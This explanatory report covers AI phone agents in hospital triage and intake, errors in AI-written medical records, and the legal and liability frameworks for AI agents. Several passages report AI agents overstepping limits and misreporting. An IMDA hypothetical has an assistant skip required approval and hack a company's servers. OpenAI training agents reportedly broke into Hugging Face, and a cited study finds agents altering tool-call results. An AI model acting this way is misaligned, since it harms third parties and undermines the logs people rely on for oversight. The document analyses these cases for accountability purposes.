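Cancer patients phone a triage line when treatment makes them ill, but also to move an appointment or ask about a form. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported on 3 December that Duke was extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its locations after a pilot in which the share of calls going straight to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, puts the share at 75% before and 26% after, and gives a projected saving of 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year, or about four full-time jobs. The agent, Sage, from the vendor Ellipsis Health, collects the caller's details and filters out requests that are not clinical.

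Deciding whether a request is clinical is a medical judgement. Duke does not appear to have published the rule for making that decision or said when a nurse takes over. Of every 100 calls, 49 that used to reach a nurse first now go somewhere else first. The 26% figure would be the same whether all 49 were about parking and appointments, which would make the pilot a success, or one came from a chemotherapy patient with a slight fever. Yesil points out that such a fever can signal a life-threatening infection.

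The case for Sage is that patients with a fever used to wait behind people asking about parking. If so, urgent callers should now reach a nurse sooner, and Duke could publish the waiting times. Nurses could also listen to a random sample of the calls that Sage did not send to them. If none of 300 such calls needed a nurse, the true proportion needing one would probably be below 1%, by the same arithmetic as for AMIE's supervised chats. Even 1% may be too high on a cancer line, so Duke would need a comparable figure for the staff who used to sort calls.

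Duke does not seem to have run a controlled comparison, which would be better evidence. Tundra Space's *Virtual Agent Feasibility in Oncology Patients (NTT Data)*, an entry in a research directory, lists a Duke trial as withdrawn. The trial would have randomly assigned cancer patients to a virtual or human agent for help with home monitoring devices.

Sage can also do more than the reported pilot required. In April 2026 Ellipsis Health announced that it was adding symptom-assessment protocols from the company Clearstep. Nothing published shows that Duke uses them. If Duke switched them on, callers would hear the same voice on the same number, but Sage would be assessing symptoms as well as sorting calls. Duke's log should show which functions were active on each date.

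### From forgotten passwords to patient routing

Catholic Health first used its telephone agent on the help desk for MyChart, the website and app where patients read test results and message their doctors. The desk received about 5,000 calls a month at $10 each, and one caller in ten hung up before anyone answered. Allyson Collins, the hospital group's vice president of digital strategy, describes the agent in *Catholic Health* (2026), an interview published by its vendor, Notable. Collins says it helps callers with usernames, passwords, bills and adding a proxy, meaning a relative or carer who may use the patient's account. It can text callers a link after they agree aloud.

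Collins's team wrote step-by-step instructions for each task and ran more than 100 test scenarios. They graded conversations on whether the agent understood the request, followed its instructions, kept to the required tone, transferred the caller when necessary, and avoided hallucinations. Any mention of an emergency or urgency required an immediate transfer to a live agent. AI graded the calls as perfect, pass or fail. For the first few days after launch, staff monitored calls hourly and discovered that the instructions had not allowed for differences between the MyChart website and the app.

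The group has published how the agent affected its workload, but not the grades. By January 2026 the agent had taken more than 25,000 calls and finished 57% of them without a person. Becker's Hospital Review later reported 64%, in an article on a conference session by Collins and Notable's chief medical officer. Notable's *Faster access for patients with AI-Powered MyChart support* says the rate rose from 30%, but in the interview 30% was the target and 52% the first result. The projected saving of $350,000 a year is close to 57% of the $600,000 that the calls used to cost, so it probably leaves out the price of the software.

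Helping with forgotten passwords is a medically safe place to begin, but a MyChart password opens a patient's medical record, so this agent has the same problem Meta's did. Catholic Health has not said whether the link goes only to a phone number already on file, or how many links reached the wrong person.

It has since moved on to its main patient access lines, which take about 600,000 calls a year. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the first uses there are identity checks, triage and routing.

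| | Duke | Catholic Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent decides | Whether a call needs a triage nurse | What the caller wants and whether to transfer; now also routing |
| When a person takes over | No published rule | Any mention of an emergency or urgency; problems the agent cannot solve |
| Published results | Share of calls going straight to nurses; projected hours saved | Calls taken, share finished without a person, projected savings, hold times |
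| Missing results | Urgent calls misrouted, waiting time for urgent callers, harm to patients | Call grades, access given to the wrong person, emergencies missed |

### A scheduling call with an emergency inside it

Suppose Maria phones a cancer centre about her father, who had chemotherapy nine days ago. She wants to move his Tuesday appointment because he has been shivering since last night and would rather stay in bed. An agent answers. Much can go wrong before her father's record is updated:

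| Step | Worst error | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and disclosure | Maria thinks she has told a nurse | The notice played, with its wording and time, and her reply |
| Caller identity | The agent treats Maria as the patient | Separate fields for caller, patient, relationship and authority |
| Symptom capture | "Shivering" never reaches the notes | The audio, kept beside the transcript |
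| Urgency | The agent handles the call as scheduling only | An urgency rating for every call, including routine ones, with the words behind it |
| Handover | The agent transfers the call and nobody picks up | The name of the nurse who accepted, and when |
| Entry in the patient record | "No fever", though the agent never asked | A field that separates "no" from "not asked", linked to the audio |

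The opening notice should tell Maria that she is talking to software, that the hospital is recording the call and that an outside company processes it. If she thinks she has told a nurse about the shivering, she has no reason to phone again. Collins told the Becker's conference that patients do not mind whether they are dealing with a person or AI "as long as they get the help they need". That may be true when they call about passwords, but the difference matters when they report symptoms.

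Checking identity is harder when the caller is not the patient. The American Hospital Association's *Amazon Introduces Agentic AI for Health Care Providers* (2026) describes a product that verifies callers in conversation against their health record. Maria could pass a check of her father's name and date of birth, but so could an estranged relative. The agent has to establish who is calling, which patient the call concerns, and what the caller may hear or change. If it identifies the patient by phone number, it may file her father's symptoms in Maria's own record, where his doctors are unlikely to see them.

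HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, gives hospitals usable categories for people other than the patient. A personal representative, such as the holder of a healthcare power of attorney or usually the parent of a young child, can act for the patient. A relative who helps with care can generally receive the information relevant to that help if the patient agrees or does not object. Teenagers are harder to handle because many states let them consent to some kinds of care, such as contraception, and a parent may then have no right to know about it. An agent that reads out a daughter's upcoming appointments to her mother could reveal that care.

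Checking a caller's authority should not delay an urgent call. HIPAA restricts what the hospital discloses but does not stop it from receiving information, so a neighbour with no authority can still report that a patient is shivering. The agent should take the report, alert a nurse, and check authority only before disclosing patient information. Hippocratic AI (2026), another vendor, advertises an agent that coordinates caregivers' authorisations, but its announcement gives no error rate for that task.

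Even good triage software depends on classifying the problem correctly at the start. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* reports a test of a University of California San Diego chatbot that follows 100 medical flowcharts. In more than 30,000 simulated conversations, the chatbot followed its flowchart's steps correctly over 99% of the time but chose the right flowchart only about 84% of the time. Similarly, an agent could follow the "change an appointment" script perfectly for Maria even if her call needed a different one.

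Catholic Health's transfer rule might not catch Maria's call either, because she never says "emergency" or "urgent" and may not know that shivering after chemotherapy is urgent. Infinitus (2026), which sells agents for healthcare calls, offers software that scores the medical severity of every exchange, whatever reason the caller gave for phoning. That design suits Maria's call better. The company also reports that the software has missed no emergencies in real use. Outsiders can't tell how much that proves without knowing how many emergencies there were and how anyone looked for missed ones among the calls rated routine.

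A hospital can look for these mistakes itself. Each week it could list the patients who called, were not transferred to a nurse, and came to its emergency department within two days. Some would have come however the call was handled, and the list would miss patients who went to another hospital. But these calls would be the most likely to contain a mistake, so a nurse could listen to their recordings.

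TriageLogic (2026) sells a more cautious system, in which software collects the symptoms but a nurse reviews every case before it closes. Urgent cases go to a nurse immediately, and patients can ask for one at any time. In early use, more than 65% of patients completed their request through the automated process. Reviewing every case takes more of nurses' time than keeping them out of routine calls, but it would have given a nurse a chance to read about the shivering. If the hospital can't have a nurse review every call, it might at least require review for patients in active chemotherapy, whom it can identify from their records.

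### An illness the patient never had

In 2025 a man in London was invited to a diabetes screening although he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that the diagnosis came from a summary in his medical record by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health. The summary also included suspected heart disease and the address of a hospital that did not exist. Patient Safety Learning, which carries part of the story, adds that he had been to hospital around that time with severe tonsillitis. The summary left out the tonsillitis and instead recorded chest pain and breathlessness, which it attributed to likely angina.

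The patient found the source when he requested his full record, where the entry was labelled "generated by Annie AI". An NHS representative said that the practice made limited, supervised use of AI and that this was a one-off case of human error. If a person was supervising, they missed the wrong summary, and the label identified only the software. If the entry had also included the reviewer's name and a link to the hospital's letter, the practice could have established within minutes what the reviewer had missed.

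Other patients have reported similar problems, though their complaints don't show how common these problems are. In Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026), a patient who used Anima's triage system describes several occasions when the doctor had not seen what the patient had entered. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (August 2026) reports Healthwatch England's warning about software that writes up consultations. One such tool replaced a prescribed drug with another of a similar name. Patients were often the ones who noticed these errors.

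A wrong statement in a chat does harm once, when someone believes it, but a wrong entry in a medical record can do harm repeatedly. It can trigger an automatic invitation, pass into a referral letter, and reappear in a later summary, where it looks like confirmation from a second source. Telephone agents can spread the error further. According to Ellipsis Health (2026), Sage draws on clinical records, documents its assessments automatically and remembers a patient's earlier answers. An agent that reads a mistaken "diabetes" entry may ask the patient about blood sugar and add another note under that heading. Pennic (2026), in *Ellipsis Health Acquires Kouper Health to Unify Vocal Empathy*, reports that in November 2026 Ellipsis Health bought a business that specialises in navigating health records, so the connection between its agent and patients' records is likely to get closer.

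The London patient was lucky that his false diagnosis prompted a letter. The angina entry might otherwise have gone unnoticed until an emergency doctor or an insurer read it. Hospitals can look for such entries by listing every diagnosis that first appears in text written by software and checking whether a test, prescription or clinician's note supports it. They can also show patients new entries soon after the visit or call. But if the agent had put Maria's father's symptoms in her record, he could read his whole record without finding the mistake.

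The practice should mark a false entry as wrong rather than delete it, because deletion would destroy the evidence of what doctors had relied on. It should keep the original text on file, take the diagnosis off the active list so that it stops triggering invitations, and notify everyone who received a copy. It should then check the other entries that the same software version wrote and the same person reviewed. In the United States, HIPAA lets patients request an amendment. The hospital has 60 days to respond and can extend this once by 30 days. If it refuses because it considers the entry accurate, the patient can add a statement of disagreement. If it accepts, it must make reasonable efforts to inform people who may have relied on the wrong information.

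### HIPAA's rules on logs and vendors

HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic health information, but it does not say which fields to record. A log showing that Sage opened a patient's record at 10:02 and wrote to it at 10:06 could satisfy the rule without including the urgency rating or the words it was based on. The rule is mainly about who had access to data, but most of the errors in Maria's call happen while the software is authorized to use the data.

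HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to keep the documentation it calls for, such as policies and records of required reviews and assessments, for six years. People often say this covers logs too, but the text does not expressly include raw logs, and state law determines how long hospitals keep medical records. Keeping the log of an agent's calls for six years is still sensible, since a missed infection can lead to a lawsuit years later.

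A vendor such as Ellipsis Health or Notable that handles patient data for a hospital is a business associate under HIPAA. It must sign a contract limiting what it does with the data, and federal regulators can penalise it directly for violating the Security Rule. The same applies to its subcontractors, which would include a model developer that processes the transcripts. The vendor must tell the hospital about a breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. A hospital that wants to hear sooner can set a shorter deadline in the contract.

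In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule that would require hospitals to get written verification of their vendors' safeguards every year. The current rule applies until a final version takes effect. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so enforcement depends largely on regulators.

### What patients hear, and when software becomes a medical device

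Since 1 January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's health to disclose this in the message and explain how to reach a person. On a phone call, the patient has to hear this at the beginning and the end. The law exempts administrative messages, such as those about scheduling and billing, and messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed.

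Maria's call shows the weakness of the administrative exemption. It begins as scheduling, which requires no notice, and becomes clinical when the word "shivering" comes up, too late to give the notice at the start of the call. A California clinic would be safer giving the notice on every call. The law does not govern what Duke or Catholic Health tells patients in North Carolina or New York, though either could adopt the wording voluntarily.

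Whether federal law treats software as a medical device depends on what the software is for. Congress has excluded software used for a healthcare facility's administration, such as help with passwords and appointment changes. It has also excluded some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, as long as they can examine the basis for each recommendation and do not rely mainly on the recommendation itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated its guidance on this second exclusion in January 2026. A summary that shows the nurse the caller's own words beside a suggested urgency rating could reasonably qualify for it.

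The exclusion for professionals does not cover advice given directly to patients. But the FDA said in a 2022 policy on software and mobile apps that it did not intend to enforce device requirements against software that uses a symptom questionnaire to recommend a suitable type of facility. An agent that tells Maria to take her father to an emergency department, or that he can wait until Tuesday, may fall under that policy. The policy does not require the hospital to show how often the agent is right. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, counts emergency triage of patients as a high-risk use.

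Guidance is also easier to change than a statute, and some companies seem to expect closer control. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that Hippocratic AI's agent at WellSpan, a health system whose phone line takes more than 160,000 calls a month, will also handle follow-up calls and chronic disease monitoring. The agreement lists regulated clinical triage separately, as an item for joint development. Other hospitals could also keep triage separate, so that an agent does not take on triage duties gradually through software updates.

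### Lawsuits over recorded calls

Recording calls protects patients when something goes wrong, but exposes the hospital and its vendor to wiretapping claims. California's Invasion of Privacy Act generally requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to recording, and allows damages of $5,000 per violation. For 25,000 calls, the theoretical total would be $125 million.

The leading case is *Ambriz v. Google*. Callers to companies including Verizon sued over Google's call-centre software, whose virtual agent can answer first and then keep recording and analysing the call after a human employee takes over (Inside Class Actions, 2024). The judge dismissed the complaint in June 2024 but let an amended version proceed in February 2025. The court had to decide whether Google was just the companies' recording device or an outsider listening in. According to Goodwin (2025), it held that a vendor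 can count as an outsider if it has the "capability" to use the calls for its own benefit. ZwillGen (2025) notes that callers at this stage may not have to show that the vendor ever did so.

The case is still undecided. MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026) reports that in June Google moved to dismiss a third amended complaint, arguing that its customers had told callers that service providers would record and use the calls.

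Other courts have disagreed on such claims. In August 2025, a judge let a similar claim proceed against ConverseNow, whose assistant had taken a caller's order for Domino's pizza (Wilson Sonsini, 2025). In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, the case closest to healthcare, which concerned software that captured and transcribed calls to dental clinics (Holland & Knight, 2026). That complaint relied only on the federal Wiretap Act, which generally allows recording if one party to the call consents, and not on a state law like California's. In July 2026, a court in California found in *Thele v. Google*, a case about AI features in Gmail and other programs, that alleging a tool's capability was not enough. According to Inside Class Actions, the plaintiffs had to allege what the tool actually did with their data to show a harm that a federal court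 could hear.

North Carolina and New York require only one party's consent to record a call, so Duke and Catholic Health face less risk than a clinic in Los Angeles, though a patient may still phone from California. Detecting callers' emotions could also create legal risk. Holland & Knight describes a ruling that undisclosed sentiment detection by a third party was enough to allege eavesdropping, and Ellipsis Health says that Sage analyses vocal cues to assess callers' emotions.

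HIPAA already requires hospitals, unlike pizza chains, to limit by contract how a vendor uses their calls. Those limits vary, and Ellipsis Health says it trained Sage on more than 3 million clinical conversations. If a hospital does not want its patients' calls used that way, the contract should forbid it and the vendor's system should prevent it, since a court applying the *Ambriz* test might consider what the vendor could do as well as what it promised. The hospital should keep the recorded notice for each call with the audio, because if Maria later sues over the recording, the hospital will have to prove what she heard before she mentioned her father.

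## Laws, bills and contracts: who must keep records and who pays

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require a hospital that uses software to triage emergency patients to keep the software's logs for at least six months. The Act sets no such rule for a shop's refund agent or an office copilot, whose records depend on what the vendor built and what the deployer chose to keep. A contract can settle how the vendor and deployer share the cost of a failure, but it usually cannot take away the claim of a patient or customer who never signed it.

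### Three workflows under the EU AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act concern high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III or because it belongs to a product, such as a medical device, that already needs outside certification. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. According to the law firm Cooley, the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, so an American vendor can be a provider too.

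An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review reports that the duties for uses on the Annex III list now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems embedded in products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the trade body Leaseurope. The amendment did not roll back anything already in force, and it added two prohibited practices, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The law firm Cobalt notes that the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026.

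| | Support agent | Research copilot | Patient intake agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50: people must know they are dealing with AI | Yes | Yes, unless obvious, as it usually is to staff | Yes |
| Article 6: high-risk? | Normally no | Normally no | Yes, if it triages emergency patients or is a device that needs outside certification |
| Article 12: automatic event logs | No duty | No duty | Yes, if high-risk |
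| Articles 14 and 26: human oversight | No duty | No duty | Yes, if high-risk |
| Article 26: deployer keeps the logs | No duty | No duty | At least six months, if high-risk |

The main duty for a support agent is the provider's: it has to design the software to tell people, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. If Cursor's support bot wrote to European customers today, signing its emails "Sam" would not be enough. A shop that builds its own agent is the provider and has to add the notice itself, while a shop that rents a finished agent can expect the vendor to include it.

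A support agent becomes high-risk if it assesses a consumer's creditworthiness, a use listed in Annex III. Explaining to a Klarna customer why Klarna refused a purchase would probably not count, but deciding whether the customer can afford more time to pay might.

An internal copilot can also become high-risk through the way a company uses it. Annex III lists monitoring and evaluating workers' performance as a high-risk use. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that regularly asked its copilot to rank staff for redundancy could therefore have duties the copilot's vendor never had.

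Whether an intake agent is high-risk depends on what it does with the patient's answers. Annex III covers "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", and collecting a history before a routine appointment is not triage. An agent like Duke's would be a harder case for a European hospital, because it decides whether a cancer patient with a fever reaches a nurse. The vendor might argue that the agent performs only a narrow preparatory task, which can take a listed use out of the high-risk category if the vendor documents its reasons. That argument seems weak when the agent decides who answers the call.

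Whether software is high-risk by the medical-device route depends on its purpose. Under EU device rules, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs certification by an outside body, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. PreA, which suggested diagnoses and tests to Chinese specialists, would probably qualify if a company sold it in Europe. Software that only passes on the patient's own words has a better case for staying outside this route. A triage agent could be high-risk by both routes, so its deployer would be wise to plan for the earlier of the two dates.

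Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to give this job to people with the necessary training and authority. Neither article specifies whether a nurse must approve each urgency rating beforehand, watch the calls live or review them afterwards. Article 14 also requires oversight in proportion to the risk, which weakens a hospital's case for reviewing calls only at the end of each shift, since a patient with chest pain can't wait that long.

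### Are six months of logs enough?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that providers and deployers can spot risks and monitor how the system works. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified each match. A hospital's triage log could therefore satisfy both Article 12 and HIPAA without recording the words that led to an urgency rating or the name of the nurse who accepted the handover.

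The deployer of a high-risk system must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Microsoft's Copilot log has a default retention period of 180 days, a few days short of six months. The shortfall doesn't matter while Copilot is not high-risk, but a company that used it to evaluate staff would have to lengthen that period.

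Keeping logs for six months would have covered the Instagram takeovers, which Meta discovered after 44 days, but injured patients have much longer than that to sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers AI systems put on the market after 9 December 2026, generally gives injured people three years from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, but a hospital or vendor that lawfully deleted its logs after six months can't disclose them. Anyone who runs an intake agent should therefore keep its logs for about as long as the medical record.

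### Who builds the log and who protects it

Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance over a statute of this kind. IMDA's framework for agents, which sets out the levels of human involvement described at the start, recommends that deployers tell users what an agent can do, what data it can access and where to escalate a problem, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It also recommends that staff who use agents in their work learn about common failures such as hallucinations.

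The second Singapore Consensus, a July 2026 report with more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and government institutes, divides the work of logging in more detail. In its guidance on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make the agent's developer responsible for designing the log. The log should capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and traces of the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The developer should also give users a way to see what the agent did for them. The deployer adapts the logging to its own setting, protects the log against tampering, and uses it for monitoring and alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them has to keep the records consistent.

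This division suits a company that runs the agent on its own systems, but it fits Copilot less well because Microsoft writes and stores the log. The list of contents also omits a person's approval of an action, the field that would have settled the question of the $240 refund. The Consensus comes closer in a separate principle on identity, which covers on whose behalf an agent acted and with what authorisation.

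Logs must also be protected from the agent itself. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was training broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation that found agents altering the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. A support agent is much less likely to do this, but storing the log where the agent cannot write to it takes little effort.

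### An agent that harms strangers

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a discussion paper published in May 2026, examines who pays when an agent injures someone who is not party to any of the contracts. More than 20 contributors from law firms, universities, government and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, worked through a hypothetical case.

Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y and has told it to ask her before any high-impact action. One night she instructs it to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs a document with her details, but Company Z, which stores it, is down for maintenance. In its reasoning, the agent notes that it should ask Alice, that she is asleep, and that the class may fill up. Instead of asking her, it hacks into Z's servers. This causes more downtime for Z, and the agent accidentally publishes documents belonging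 to Z's other customers, some of whom become victims of identity theft.

Y's terms of use make Alice responsible for whatever the agent does. Those terms bind Alice and Y, but neither Z nor the people whose documents leaked agreed to them. Their likeliest claim against Y or the model's developer is negligence, and it runs into trouble at each step:

- Duty of care. Y never dealt with the victims, and a court may be reluctant to hold that Y owes a duty to the whole world.
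- Breach. Y may have tested the agent and built in approval requests, and Alice gave sensible instructions. Each party may have taken reasonable care.
- Causation. The hack may have come from the model's training, Y's design or the prompt. The agent's written reasoning is evidence, but it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.
- Remoteness. The law generally asks whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Some contributors thought that a leap from booking a class to hacking a server was too remote even so.

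Most of the group thought that existing law could handle many cases. That seems right for cases involving a deployer's own customers or patients. The tribunal readily found that Air Canada owed Jake Moffatt a duty of care, and hospitals have long owed one to their patients. A stranger whose personal details a company's research copilot sent to the wrong person would have a harder case.

The group also considered strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof that it was careless. Victims would avoid a long dispute about which layer failed, and the companies could divide the cost among themselves afterwards. But a company that tested its agent thoroughly would pay as much as one that did not, and the total could be very large. The paper mentions compromises, such as a cap or strict liability only for high-risk uses and consumer products. It also raises record-keeping duties and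 legal presumptions in favour of victims. These seem the most useful ideas for support and intake, where the duty is usually clear and the company holds the evidence. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* points out that an ordinary consumer will never see the system logs.

### The US bill on hacking by agents

The Hugging Face incident and others like it exposed a gap in US criminal law. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the law professor Paul Ohm says OpenAI's account would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove the defendant knew the access was unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not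 bring a charge under the current law. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju thinks only the first company this happened to can plead ignorance.

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which has not become law. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make operators liable under the hacking law if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group.

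Software has no state of mind, so it is unclear whose recklessness would count in deciding an operator's liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an op-ed in which Hawley wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, a deployer's best defence would be records made before the incident, such as those of the permissions it granted and the tests it ran.

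An ordinary support or intake failure would not fall under the bill:

| Failure | Hacking? | Likely result under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot misstates a fare rule | No | Outside |
| A copilot summarises a confidential email that the employee may open | Probably not, since the employee has access | Outside |
| A support tool sends a thief a password reset link | Yes, by the thief | Probably outside, unless a court blames the tool's operator for the thief's access |
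| An intake agent rates a dangerous fever as routine | No | Outside |
| An intake agent uses a password it found to open another hospital's records | Yes, by the agent | Inside, if the operator or developer was at fault as the bill requires |

The last case is invented, but it resembles what OpenAI's agents did with exposed credentials. Hawley's own example, an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency department, also involves an attack on the hospital rather than an error in its intake software. For everyday failures, Americans would still depend on negligence, consumer protection and health privacy law.

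### Vendor terms and the person harmed

Senators are proposing more liability for developers, but some vendors are moving it to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes how the updated terms of one of the biggest AI providers make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions.

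The cap can be small compared with the harm. Suppose a clinic pays an intake vendor $4,000 a month under the same kind of cap, and a court awards $900,000 to a patient whose infection the agent missed. The vendor would owe the clinic at most $48,000, even if the fault lay entirely in its model, and the clinic or its insurer would pay the remaining $852,000.

These terms do not bind the patient, because contracts generally create rights and duties only for the parties that made them. The patient can sue the clinic whatever it agreed with its vendor, and may also have a claim against the vendor. The EU's Product Liability Directive bars companies from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not a purely financial loss like Moffatt's.

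A deployer can also put a disclaimer in its customer terms, but the law limits this too, even if customers have agreed to it. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, for example, prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence and allows other exclusions only if they are reasonable. A shop might reasonably limit its liability for late replies, but it would have more trouble justifying a term that let it ignore its AI agent's promise of a refund. Disclaimers also have limited effect on people who use a company's AI without paying for it. According to the Malaysian law firm HHQ, Google's warning about accuracy did not protect it from liability for wrong AI search summaries.

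### When the customer brings the agent

Customers are starting to use their own agents, and companies want them to be responsible for what those agents do. In November 2026, Ally Bank warned customers by email that AI services could misunderstand instructions and cause significant losses. Citi changed its user agreement to make customers responsible for what third-party agents do in their accounts, and Target's terms treat purchases by a customer's agent as authorised, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

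A customer's agreement with the bank binds the customer, unlike a vendor's terms with a clinic. But a bank cannot make customers waive their rights under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which limits their losses from unauthorised transfers. It is hard to decide which transfers count as unauthorised. Under the federal rules, a transfer generally doesn't count if the customer gave the login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. Regulators probably had relatives and friends in mind, and it is not settled how the rule applies to software that pays $600 when its user told it to pay $60.

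To dispute the payment, the customer needs to prove what they told the agent. The bank has records of only the login and the transfer, while the agent's provider has the instruction. A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner would help in this kind of dispute. According to *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, it would require providers of such agents to keep real-time records that the user can review, and would impose duties that no contract could waive.

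Contracts get more complicated when each side uses an agent. Suppose a customer's shopping agent talks a shop's support agent into an 80% discount. Dickinson Wright notes that under US state laws on electronic transactions, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. A party can sometimes escape a contract if the other side knew about its mistake, but here the other side is software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a glitch caused two companies' trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court let the trades stand because the winning side's programmer had not known of the mistake when writing the program. One judge disagreed and would have asked whether any reasonable trader could have thought the price was genuine. Those programs followed fixed rules, whereas nobody who builds a shopping agent on a language model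 can know in advance what deals it will make. Asking what the programmer knew would therefore nearly always favour the agent's owner. The dissenting judge's test seems to suit such agents better, though it would leave shops and customers less certain which deals will stand.

### Insurance for AI errors

A deployer that cannot pass the cost to its vendor can try to insure it. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began to insure losses from errors by chatbots and other AI tools. The policy pays if the software performs worse than the insurer expected, so the deployer needs test results from before the policy began as well as logs of the failure. Other insurers are moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, a US company that drafts standard policy wording, has offered insurers optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.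 A clinic should therefore check whether its insurer has added one before assuming that its existing policy covers an intake agent.

Hua and colleagues propose a different scheme, in which the company providing an agent deposits money to back specific promises. For the shop's refund rule, the promise might be "no refund above $100 without prior approval". Software records each tool call and approval and regularly stores a mathematical fingerprint of the record on a public blockchain, so nobody can change the record unnoticed. A user who suspects a violation posts a bond and files a claim. The provider then has three days to hand over the record to an independent verifier. If the record shows a violation, the user receives a fixed payment from the deposit.

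If the provider's record is missing or does not match the fingerprints, the provider loses the dispute. This rule is a stricter version of the adverse inference that the tribunal drew against Air Canada, and it gives the company that holds the log a reason to look after it.

In tests, the scheme caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The figure rose to 79.8% when the agents were changed to record authorisations as separate fields. The scheme wrongly reported violations in about 7% of cases. It works only for rules that a program can check, so it could not decide whether an intake agent should have recognised a dangerous fever. The payment is the same whatever the loss. Only people registered for the session can claim, so Alice could receive a payment but Z and the identity theft victims could not.

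Compulsory insurance could reach such strangers. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a Washington panel discussed a scheme for catastrophic AI risks modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires US nuclear plants to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Such a scheme would be excessive for an ordinary support agent. For telephone triage, a hospital could require its vendor to carry enough insurance to cover a serious injury.

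### Does each party pay for the layer it controls?

IMDA's group generally favoured allocating responsibility by control, access to information and closeness to users. In practice, the person harmed usually claims from the company they dealt with, whichever layer failed:

| Failure | Who controlled the layer | Who faces the claim first | Can it recover the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot invents a refund rule | Vendor (model); shop (sources, instructions) | Shop | Often only up to the vendor's cap |
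| Support tool skips an address check | Meta | Meta | No outside vendor to pay |
| Copilot's log omits the files it opened | Microsoft | Company that relied on the log | Depends on Microsoft's terms |
| Intake agent rates a fever as routine | Vendor (model, questions); hospital (transfer rule, staff) | Hospital; in the EU, possibly the vendor too | Depends on the contract |

Only Meta clearly bears the cost of its own layer, because it controlled every layer. There is a good argument for letting customers claim from the deployer, because it chose the vendor, can be found and can bargain over the contract, while customers can't choose, find or bargain with the vendor. But if the vendor's liability to the deployer is capped at a year's fees, the vendor has less reason to repair a fault that costs deployers far more, though it may still fear losing their business.

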